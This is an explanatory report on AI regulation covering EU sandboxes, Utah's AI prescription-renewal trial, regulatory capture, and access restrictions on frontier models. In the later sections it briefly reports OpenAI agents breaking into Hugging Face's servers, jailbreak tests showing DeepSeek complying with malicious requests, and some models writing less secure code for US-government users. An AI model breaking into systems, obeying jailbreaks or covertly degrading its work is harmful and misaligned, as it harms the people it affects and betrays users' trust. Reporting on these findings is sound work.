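Article 59 relaxes one rule by letting firms in a sandbox reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, if they are developing AI for a substantial public interest such as health care or transport safety and anonymous data would not be enough. A firm could, for example, train a program to detect tumours on a hospital's old scans without asking each patient again. It must keep the scans in an isolated environment, may not use the work to make decisions about those patients, and must delete the data afterwards.

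### Testing on the public

A sandbox test may use only old data on a firm's own computers. Testing in real-world conditions means trying a system on people in the setting where it would operate, such as applicants for an actual job. Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* explains that this can happen inside a sandbox. Article 60 also allows it outside one, but the firm then gets no continuing advice. The firm sends a plan to the national authority, and in some countries the plan counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. The firm may then test for six months, which can be extended once by another six months.

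People in such a test must first give informed consent. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted, and the firm must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. The main exception is for police, who do not need consent if asking for it would prevent the test.

Consent is harder to give freely in settings such as hiring, where an applicant may worry that the employer will hold it against her if she refuses to let software rank her. The consent rule is written for tests outside a sandbox. Inside a sandbox, the authority and the firm must agree on safeguards for the people affected, so an applicant's right to refuse could depend on how carefully officials drafted the plan.

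### Spain's 12 systems and a later deadline for everyone else

The AI Act originally gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox or join another country's. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing by Marcelin that the European Parliament's research service published in April 2026, reports that only Spain had a sandbox in operation as of August 2025. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures leave one of the 27 members unaccounted for, and some countries may have made progress since.

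Spain's sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025 the Spanish authority, AESIA, published guidelines on complying with the Act, based on its experience with the sandbox. The guidelines help firms that never took part, which partly makes up for the confidentiality of exit reports. But 12 systems are too few to show whether a sandbox brings safer products to market or gets them there faster.

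On 24 July, nine days before the sandboxes were due, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which changed the Act's timetable. Member states now have until 2 August 2027 to set up the sandboxes, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

The same amendments postponed the recruitment firm's main obligations to 2 December 2027, so the delay matters less to it. Under the old timetable, the sandboxes and those obligations would have started on the same day. The sandboxes now come four months before the obligations, but that is still too little time. If the firm's country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day and the firm applies at once, it may not hear back until November 2027. A six-month test would then end in May 2028, five months after the obligations took effect. A Spanish competitor could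 have had its answers two years earlier.

The amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox, with priority for small and medium-sized firms. It will probably not help this firm, because ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* limits it to systems that the AI Office supervises, which seldom include products that a 15-person company builds on someone else's model. The firm might also have to wait longer, since CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2028 as the earliest expected start for the EU sandbox.

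In the meantime, the firm can read Spain's guidelines or run a real-world test under Article 60. The amendments extended the rules on these tests from August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing and AI regulatory sandbox*. But a firm that wanted a sandbox because it couldn't afford lawyers will struggle to write a test plan alone.

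Opening more sandboxes quickly would create a different problem. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more money and staff than others, and that firms might choose the least strict. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* requires the Commission to set common rules for the whole EU, including eligibility and selection criteria. These should limit the problem, but some authorities can still apply the same criteria much less carefully than others.

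### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and allowed it to offer companies "regulatory mitigation", an agreement not to enforce particular state rules for a limited time. Zach Boyd, the office's director, said applicants typically have a product that current law forbids or treats ambiguously, and argue that legislators never meant to block it (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*).

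The best-known case is Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026. The state promises not to punish Doctronic for prescribing without a licence, or the company's doctors for renewals issued in their names but decided by the software. It also exempts the software from a telehealth rule requiring it to keep medical records and give patients access to them.

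A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software checks the photo against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illnesses. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new treatment or change a dose.

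The original list of about 190 drugs included common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, as well as contraceptives and blood thinners. It excluded controlled substances and injectables. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) stated that the list also excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But it proposed that patients taking either of two blood thinners or an anti-clotting drug should have current laboratory results on file, and that patients taking chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, should have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. It also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The state later dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

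In Utah's first trial, doctors' involvement is meant to shrink in three stages. In October 2026 the state began a second trial, in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes much firmer conditions for moving between stages in the second trial than in the first.

| | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
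|---|---|---|
| Doctors review every prescription before it is issued | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctors review every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Doctors review a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Score needed to advance | No figure in the agreement | At least 95% agreement with doctors, and no missed case that required immediate referral |

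News reports describe Doctronic's stages differently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts the first stage at 250 prescriptions for each class of drug, which would require far more checking than a first stage of 250 patients in total. In October 2026, a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

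Doctronic must send the state a monthly report with the number of renewals its software accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, any complaints and a random sample of cases. It must also report any harm it learns of. The state can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, which gives it more control than a regulator usually has over a licensed professional.

### What 91% agreement means

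In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Of every 1,000 requests, the software recommended renewal in 720 and referred 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 65. They considered about 193 of the 280 referrals justified and 87 too cautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state calling overcaution in a new system "appropriate and welcome".

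On a more favorable measure in the same results, at least one of two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. But the second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could only raise the score. A fairer check would also send the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved, to see how many mistakes both the software and the first doctor had missed. The choice of measure matters because Nolla needs 95%, so 97% would pass but 91% would not.

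The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on information the software had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a fainting spell, the doctor might not have known to ask either. The American College of Physicians (2026) also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendations too much. The state has since begun an independent review, which could address both problems if its reviewers question patients or consult their full medical records.

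About three months after the launch, no one had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. That is reassuring about the service as a whole, but it is weak evidence about the software alone, because doctors were there to catch its errors. The number of patients is also small. If 250 patients use a service without serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 patients, the same calculation would give 0.24%, or about one patient in 400. Neither stage has enough patients to rule out a rare but deadly mistake.

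Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses. The state concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and would prevent anyone from getting controlled drugs.

### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had begun. On 20 April, it called for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, notice side effects and check that a medicine still works. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper oversight by a doctor put patients at risk.

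The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before the launch. The doctors' reviews are a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but they don't answer the objection to the later stages, in which patients would receive medicine before a doctor reviewed the case, or without any doctor reviewing it.

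The two sides also disagree about what the software should be compared with. In its memo, the state argues that many ordinary renewals fall well short of the ideal, in which a doctor knows the patient and has recent test results. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency 30-day refill without contacting the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so for some the alternative to Doctronic may be running out of medicine.

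The memo acknowledges the weakness in this comparison. Emergency refills are stopgaps, whereas Doctronic treats chronic conditions, for which changes over months matter most. The database Doctronic consults shows which medicines a patient has received, but not whether their kidneys have deteriorated since the last prescription. The state considered requiring access to the patient's full record or a free video appointment, but rejected this because it would exclude some of the people who most need the service. It instead recommended encouraging patients to accept one or the other and recording why they decline. This keeps the service open to people without a regular doctor, but no one else is monitoring those patients' kidneys.

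Relations have improved since April. The state and the board have formed a joint working group, and Nolla met the board before getting approval. As a result, a doctor chosen by the board will oversee reviews of Nolla's prescriptions. The wider programme now includes outside evaluators and agreements with two large health systems, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

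Utah cannot waive federal law. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software, while the states license doctors. Doctronic considers its product part of medical practice, and its executives would not say whether they had asked the agency for permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026), which leaves the state as the main check on the trial.

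### Who pays for a harmful renewal

Utah's agreement preserves an injured patient's right to sue, and Doctronic must protect the state from any claims. Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI, but the agreement contains no insurance clause and so sets no minimum amount of cover.

Doctronic's terms of service, however, stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of the customer's fees, whichever was higher. Renewals cost $4 each, so $200 was the price of 50. A patient who had a stroke after a mistaken renewal might still have won in court, but the terms could have discouraged them from suing. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The state had approved the trial, and it would have been better to check the terms before the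 launch.

The law is unsettled even without such terms. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello explained that doctors are normally responsible for the prescriptions they sign, but that courts have hardly begun to decide whether AI companies have the same responsibility.

### Do patients know they are in a trial?

Before the chatbot discusses a renewal, Doctronic must tell the patient who runs the service, that they are talking to AI, how it will use their data and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge these notices. But the notices don't have to say that the service is a trial, that the state has suspended some of its usual rules, or which review stage the trial has reached.

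Doctronic goes further in its own proposal, promising that patients will "receive notice of the program", consent to take part and be able to ask for a doctor at any point. The proposal is part of the agreement, so the state can hold the company to this promise. But the proposal does not specify what Doctronic must tell patients in the notice. A patient could agree to use an "AI renewal program" and reasonably assume that it had already passed the tests that the trial is meant to provide.

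Patients can refuse the AI renewal by going to a doctor or pharmacist instead. This is easy for someone with a regular doctor, but someone without one may have to choose between a $4 renewal and a video visit, listed at $39 in Doctronic's proposal. That patient's consent is weaker, although removing the AI option would leave them worse off.

A better notice could state in a few sentences that the software is under test, whether a doctor checks each renewal first, and that the database may miss recent test results. The statement about the doctor's check would have to change with each stage and is the most likely to affect a patient's decision.

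### Who benefits from a sandbox?

The best-known evidence on participants comes from finance. Giulia Cornelli and three co-authors studied firms that entered the British financial regulator's sandbox, which admitted them in successive groups. They compared how much capital these firms raised before and after entry with how much was raised by firms that had not entered. Entry was associated with a 15% increase in capital raised and a 50% increase in the probability of raising any.

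The difficulty is that the regulator chose the participants, accepting only about a third of applicants in the first two rounds. Promising products and competent managers attract both officials and investors. Comparing firms that entered at different times reduces this problem because all of them eventually passed the same selection, but a firm may still apply just when it is ready to expand and would have raised money anyway.

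The result may not carry over to AI either. A British financial firm could leave the sandbox with permission to do business, which removed a large uncertainty for investors. A firm that leaves an EU sandbox gets a report that may speed up a later assessment, which investors may also value, but probably less. Capital raised also measures only the benefit to the firm. A payment company could attract more money without its customers being safer or paying lower fees.

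In Utah, Doctronic has gained the most so far. It can offer a service that would otherwise be illegal and collect data to improve it, and it has talked to regulators in Arizona. It hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Mello warns that such expansions often get less scrutiny than the first approval. Utah has gained practical knowledge, some of which appears in the stricter conditions for Nolla.

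There is much less evidence on how patients fare. The state's update mentions anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages, but the state had no robust data on benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle cites an estimate that patients' failure to take their medicine causes 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. A chatbot could help with only part of that 30%, because it includes people who cannot afford the drugs. To find out how much the chatbot helps, the state would need to compare missed doses and hospital visits among Doctronic's patients with those among similar people who renewed in the usual way.

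## Whether restrictions protect established companies

Utah's sandbox helped a young company sell something the law would otherwise forbid, but other restrictions may help companies that are already large. Paperwork that costs every firm the same amount burdens the smallest firms most. Early access to a powerful model lets chosen customers improve their products before their competitors can. A company that helps write a rule can tailor it to its own business. A developer that supplies its competitors can stop supplying them.

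A restriction can protect established companies and still be justified. Good safety rules often benefit companies that already meet them, so a large company's support for a rule is weak evidence against it.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks called Anthropic's November plan "regulatory capture", an idea that people usually trace to the economist George Stigler. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture".

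Stigler reasoned that an industry with political power would usually rather have the government keep out new rivals than give it cash, because new rivals would claim a share of the cash. He gave the example of the US airline regulator, which had not let any new major carrier start since 1938.

His most detailed case concerns trucks, which in the early 1930s were taking short-distance freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A truck does the same damage to a road however many stations it serves, so the lower limit makes sense only as protection for the railways.

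Stigler also compared weight limits in 48 states. Limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railway journeys were long, which fits his theory. But they were also looser where roads were better, as an official worried about road damage would have chosen, so private interests and a sound public reason had both shaped the limits.

Stigler thought regulation can favor small firms over large ones. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%. He attributed this to small firms having more political influence than their share of the market would suggest.

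Later economists qualified Stigler's theory. ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman noted that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. For example, the cost of proving that a new medicine works is far easier for large drug companies to bear than for small ones, and the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close or sell.

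Capture is therefore easier to suspect than to prove. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss criticise researchers who treat a plausible story as proof. For example, after large US textile firms had complied with a limit on cotton dust in mills, they stopped asking for changes to it, and an economist concluded that they valued the limit as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule might have lasted because the public supported it, or because American laws are hard to change. *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014) adds that a rule may match an industry's wishes because the industry and the public want the same thing.

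Better evidence of capture would be a draft rule that became harder on small competitors after a large company edited it, with no safety reason for the change. Officials would also raise suspicion if they demanded expensive evidence when a cheaper test would protect the public equally well, or if they exempted established companies from a rule about a danger those companies also pose. Capture is a poor explanation for a rule if experts with no stake in the industry would have written much the same one.

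OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited a draft of the White House's framework for testing new models, so the framework would be a good candidate for the first of these tests. But the government has published neither the draft nor the final text, so nobody outside the process can compare them. The June export order fits poorly with the theory that restrictions protect established companies, because it shut down the newest models of one of the largest developers.

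AI regulation seems unusually prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons: the technology changes fast, companies know much more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who recognise that they lack expertise ask for help, and much of that expertise is at the companies they regulate.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that restrictions can come to protect established companies without anyone being corrupt. It also warns that many other established groups threatened by AI, including lawyers, universities and the healthcare industry, might try to influence a regulator. Utah's medical licensing board, for instance, wanted to suspend a service that renews prescriptions for $4. The suspension would have protected doctors' income as well as patients, but the board's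 safety arguments still deserve an answer on their merits.

### A $200,000 compliance bill

Suppose a new rule requires every company that sells an AI product to do $200,000 of compliance work a year, including documentation, outside testing and legal advice. Assume that the work costs the same for companies of any size, and that each company's profit before this expense is 10% of its revenue.

| | Firm with $2 million in revenue | Firm with $2 billion in revenue |
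|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Share of revenue | 10% | 0.01% |
| Profit before the rule | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Profit after the rule | Nothing | $199.8 million |

As a share of revenue, the cost is a thousand times larger for the small firm, and it eliminates the firm's profit. Assuming equal costs exaggerates the difference, because a large company usually has more products to document. But even if the large company spent 50 times as much, the $10 million would be only 0.5% of its revenue.

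Lawmakers can reduce the problem by exempting small firms or charging them less, as the EU does with its free sandbox places. An exemption works well if the danger grows with the size of the company, but badly for a product such as recruitment software, which can treat applicants just as unfairly when a company with 15 employees makes it. An exemption with a sharp cut-off also gives a growing firm a reason to stay just below it.

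Anthropic's November plan would apply only to frontier developers, so a $2 million firm that builds an app on Claude would not have to do the risk assessments itself. Smaller developers trying to train a model that can compete with Claude have the most reason to worry.

Some safety costs rise with the amount of work a company does. OpenAI's monitoring of its agents uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, so a developer that runs half as many experiments pays about half as much for monitoring. Rules that require safety measures like this favour large companies less than rules that require a fixed amount of paperwork.

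### How long head starts lasted in 2026

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations on 7 April and released Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public on 9 June. The first partners therefore had a 63-day head start. The length of the head start varies considerably by group and kind of work.

| Head start | Began | Ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing's first members over the public | 7 April | 9 June, with Fable 5 | 63 |
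| Members added in June over the public | 2 June | 9 June, with Fable 5 | 7 |
| First members over individuals who do defensive security work | 7 April | 6 October, when individuals could apply for Mythos | 182 |
| OpenAI's partners for GPT-5.6 over the public | 26 June | 9 July | 13 |

The 63-day gap is a minimum for general use, because the public had Fable 5 for only three days before the export order ended access. Bove reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored global access, 85 days after the first partners began. For security work, 182 days is a better measure of the gap, because Fable 5's filters blocked much of that work. The gap was shorter for companies that could have Mythos 5 scan their code from August.

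A rival can also end a head start by offering an equally good model. By the time Fable 5 came out, OpenAI had a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer safeguards for security work. Leicht's *Cut Off* describes it as reportedly similar to Mythos. OpenAI limited access to that model too, so an organisation that Anthropic had turned away could apply to OpenAI, but people whom neither company would approve still had no access to either model.

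A competitor caught up faster in general-purpose models. SpaceX, which had absorbed the AI developer xAI, released Grok 4.6 in August, about seven weeks after OpenAI's partners got GPT-5.6. According to The Signal, Grok 4.6 scored the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests. The score does not show that Grok was as good as GPT-5.6 Sol at finding security flaws.

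Open-weight models take longer to catch up. The UK's AI Security Institute finds that the best Chinese ones are four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If the new estimate applies to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it on these tasks between August and November 2026.

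The value of early access depends on how the customer uses it. JPMorganChase, one of the first Glasswing members, could search its own software for flaws two months before a small bank could. But the small bank also gained, because other members were repairing operating systems and browsers that both banks use. A security firm with early access has a more direct commercial advantage, since it can sell clients a service its competitors cannot match.

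There is no good public evidence yet on how much business the early partners won. Researchers could compare the security firms that joined Glasswing in April with those that joined in June, as others have compared firms that entered the British financial sandbox at different times. The comparison would have the same weakness as those studies, because Anthropic may have chosen the most successful firms first.

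### When a supplier cuts off a competitor

An AI developer can also restrict a competitor without government help. Many companies that make software for programmers pay to use models from Anthropic or OpenAI, which also sell their own programming tools. These suppliers know that each request they answer may help a competitor win a customer.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Windsurf makes an AI coding tool, and reports had just appeared that OpenAI would buy the company for $3 billion. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf had less than a week's notice. Users on free plans and trials lost direct access to the models, but they could still connect their own Anthropic accounts. Windsurf also offered them a discount on Google's Gemini.

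Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was the reported takeover, because selling Claude to a company owned by OpenAI would be "odd". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for capacity.

The shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Anthropic restricted Windsurf in particular. The American Bazaar notes that three competing tools, Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, seemed to have direct access to Anthropic's Claude 4 models on the day they came out, while Windsurf did not.

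Later events also support Kaplan's main reason. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and Cognition, the maker of Devin, agreed to buy Windsurf. On 14 July, Wu (2025) told Cognition's staff in *Cognition’s acquisition of Windsurf* that Windsurf now had "full" access to the latest Claude models. Anthropic's computing shortage had probably not ended in six weeks, but OpenAI was no longer buying Windsurf. Devin competes with Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, so Anthropic was evidently willing to supply some competitors but objected to supplying one that would belong to another frontier developer.

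OpenAI announced a similar decision on 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the end date and ruled out supplying future models in the meantime. The 76 days' notice was the longest the contract provided for. OpenAI acted so soon because the contract gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner.

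OpenAI said it would pull its models from Cursor because it could not be confident SpaceX would obey its terms of service. It had some evidence for this concern, since Musk had admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its own models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. OpenAI also accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Musk bought the company.

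Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, answered that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", as quoted in International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. But he also said OpenAI's models made up only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Developers could have kept using them in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, through separate accounts that OpenAI could check or suspend. This suggests that OpenAI was not trying to keep its models out of Cursor altogether.

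The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the deadline in November and announced a new agreement on 2 December, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Cursor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers all the GPT-6 models. The agreement strengthens protections on the use of the models' output, which fits OpenAI's original complaint. Money may have mattered too, but neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

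Anthropic's conduct towards Musk's companies has varied. In January 2026 it stopped xAI's staff from using Claude through Cursor, according to TBPN Digest's *xAI staff were using Anthropic's Claude via Cursor* (2026). In August, when OpenAI announced its withdrawal, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, even though Cursor now belonged to the same group as xAI. Kaplan's argument against selling to a competitor could have applied here too. Anthropic may have treated the two cases differently because Cursor supplies Claude to many paying programmers, while xAI's staff were building a competing model. Leicht also mentions that Anthropic had arranged to use one of xAI's data centres, which would have given it a reason to stay on good terms.

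In both disputes, the supplier restored or kept access once its specific objection had gone, which makes it less likely that the supplier in either case was trying to destroy a small competitor. But Windsurf went weeks without reliable access to models its customers wanted, and regained it only under a new owner. A short interruption can badly hurt a start-up that depends on one supplier, whereas Cursor belonged to a group with its own models.

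### Cheaper competitors and open weights

The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that restrictions have not firmly entrenched the leading American developers, at least for ordinary uses. If they had, those developers' customers would have few alternatives and prices would probably be high. Within six months, Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models from about 50 organisations to any individual who passes its checks for defensive work.

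Prices also vary widely between competing models. Developers charge for tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Based on The Signal's figures, reading a million tokens and writing another million costs $8 with Grok 4.6, $35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $60 with Fable 5. A customer who found Grok good enough could save more than three-quarters by choosing it over Sol.

Leicht doubts that such comparisons help everyone. Efficiency gains make last year's abilities cheap, but the strongest current models have become more expensive to use. Unlike a seller of ordinary software, an AI developer needs more chips for each additional customer, so it has less reason to serve a small buyer when chips are scarce. Access to the strongest models matters most in fields such as cybersecurity, where a defender with a good model can lose to an attacker with a better one.

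Chinese open-weight models are the strongest competitors that American developers cannot switch off. They made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models, according to the Manhattan Institute, a free-market American think tank. On OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many different models, models from Chinese laboratories processed more than 45% of weekly tokens by April 2026. Neither figure measures the whole market, because a downloaded model may never be used and many large companies buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

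An open model also limits what a hosting company can charge, because anyone with suitable servers can offer the same model for less. Customers can keep using their copy after a dispute with the developer, so a company in Windsurf's position could have avoided its problem by using an open model, though probably a weaker one.

Hugging Face itself needed such an alternative in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. The company tried to use frontier models to analyse the attack, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it finished the work with GLM-5.2, a competing open-weight model from China that it ran on its own computers.

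Chinese models are not a full substitute for every user. In 2025, US government testers using common jailbreaks found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Some Chinese models also wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government. American agencies and their contractors cannot use DeepSeek. The ban shields American developers from a competitor in that market, which is another benefit Stigler expected industries to want from governments. The security evidence also gives the ban a public-interest justification. But the weakness does not come from open weights as such, because in the same tests an American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model.

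The Chinese laboratories' progress may also depend partly on access to American models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that Moonshot used Fable's answers to build its open model Kimi K3. If American developers get better at preventing this, the gap between American and Chinese models could widen again, leaving customers with a weaker alternative.

On this evidence, restrictions have given some customers a temporary advantage but have not protected the leading developers from competition in general. The risk of lasting protection is greatest in security work, where the best models remain available only to approved customers and applicants have few sellers to choose from.

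### What the remedies would cost

Publishing the criteria for access, as Anthropic already does, is probably the easiest remedy, but outsiders could not detect favouritism from the criteria alone. Developers could also publish how many organisations apply, how many they accept and how long they take to decide, broken down by the applicant's size. If firms with fewer than 50 employees waited three times as long as large ones with similar evidence, the developer would have to explain why. The main drawback of publishing the criteria is that impostors could use them to prepare better forgeries.

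An independent appeal would help applicants whose evidence a developer has misjudged. Suppose 2,000 refused applicants appeal in a year and each case takes a reviewer one day, at $1,000 a day. The appeals would cost $2 million, one-fiftieth of the value of the usage credits Anthropic offered to Glasswing members. If developers split this equally, a small one would face the same kind of fixed cost as the firm in the earlier example, so charging developers in proportion to revenue would be fairer. Reviewers would also need to see confidential evidence about the applicants' security, which could then leak from one more place.

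Shared verification would let a penetration tester prove her identity and qualifications once, to a body that several developers trust, instead of repeating the process for each. This would help small firms most, because they have the fewest people to fill in forms. But one mistaken refusal could then shut her out of every major model, so the appeal system would matter more than it does under the present arrangement. New developers would also need a right to use the service on fair terms, or the established ones could keep the approved customers to themselves.

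Longer notice would help companies whose supplier decides to cut off their access. Windsurf had less than a week's notice. Cursor had 76 days, but OpenAI and SpaceX took about 20 more to announce their new agreement, and Cursor kept its access until then only because OpenAI extended the deadline. A standard contract could guarantee 100 days' notice after a change of owner. During that period, the supplier would have to keep serving a competitor that might be copying its model, so the contract would need to limit suspicious use and make an exception for proven abuse.

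American developers want Congress to give them a safe harbour from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate against the theft and copying of their models. To increase the supply of open models, the Manhattan Institute proposes limiting the safe harbour to developers that commit to releasing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Start-ups could then base their plans on American models that no supplier could withdraw.

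Choosing which models to release is difficult. A weak model would not draw users away from Chinese models, while a strong one could help attackers or undercut the developer's own sales. The institute accepts that the range between the two is narrow. Nobody can recall the weights if evaluators miss something, so a model that fails evaluation should not be released on schedule. The antitrust exemption is also risky, because companies allowed to share information about suspected thieves could agree to shut out an ordinary competitor. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the exemption to specific security work and requiring records that antitrust officials can inspect.

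Chips would be scarce even if every access rule were fair. To address this, Leicht also suggests that US allies could offer cheap energy for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to the best models. A developer that broke this promise would lose its power supply and be left with an idle data centre. However, the host country would have to pay for the energy first, and a US government determined to restrict exports might still override the contract.
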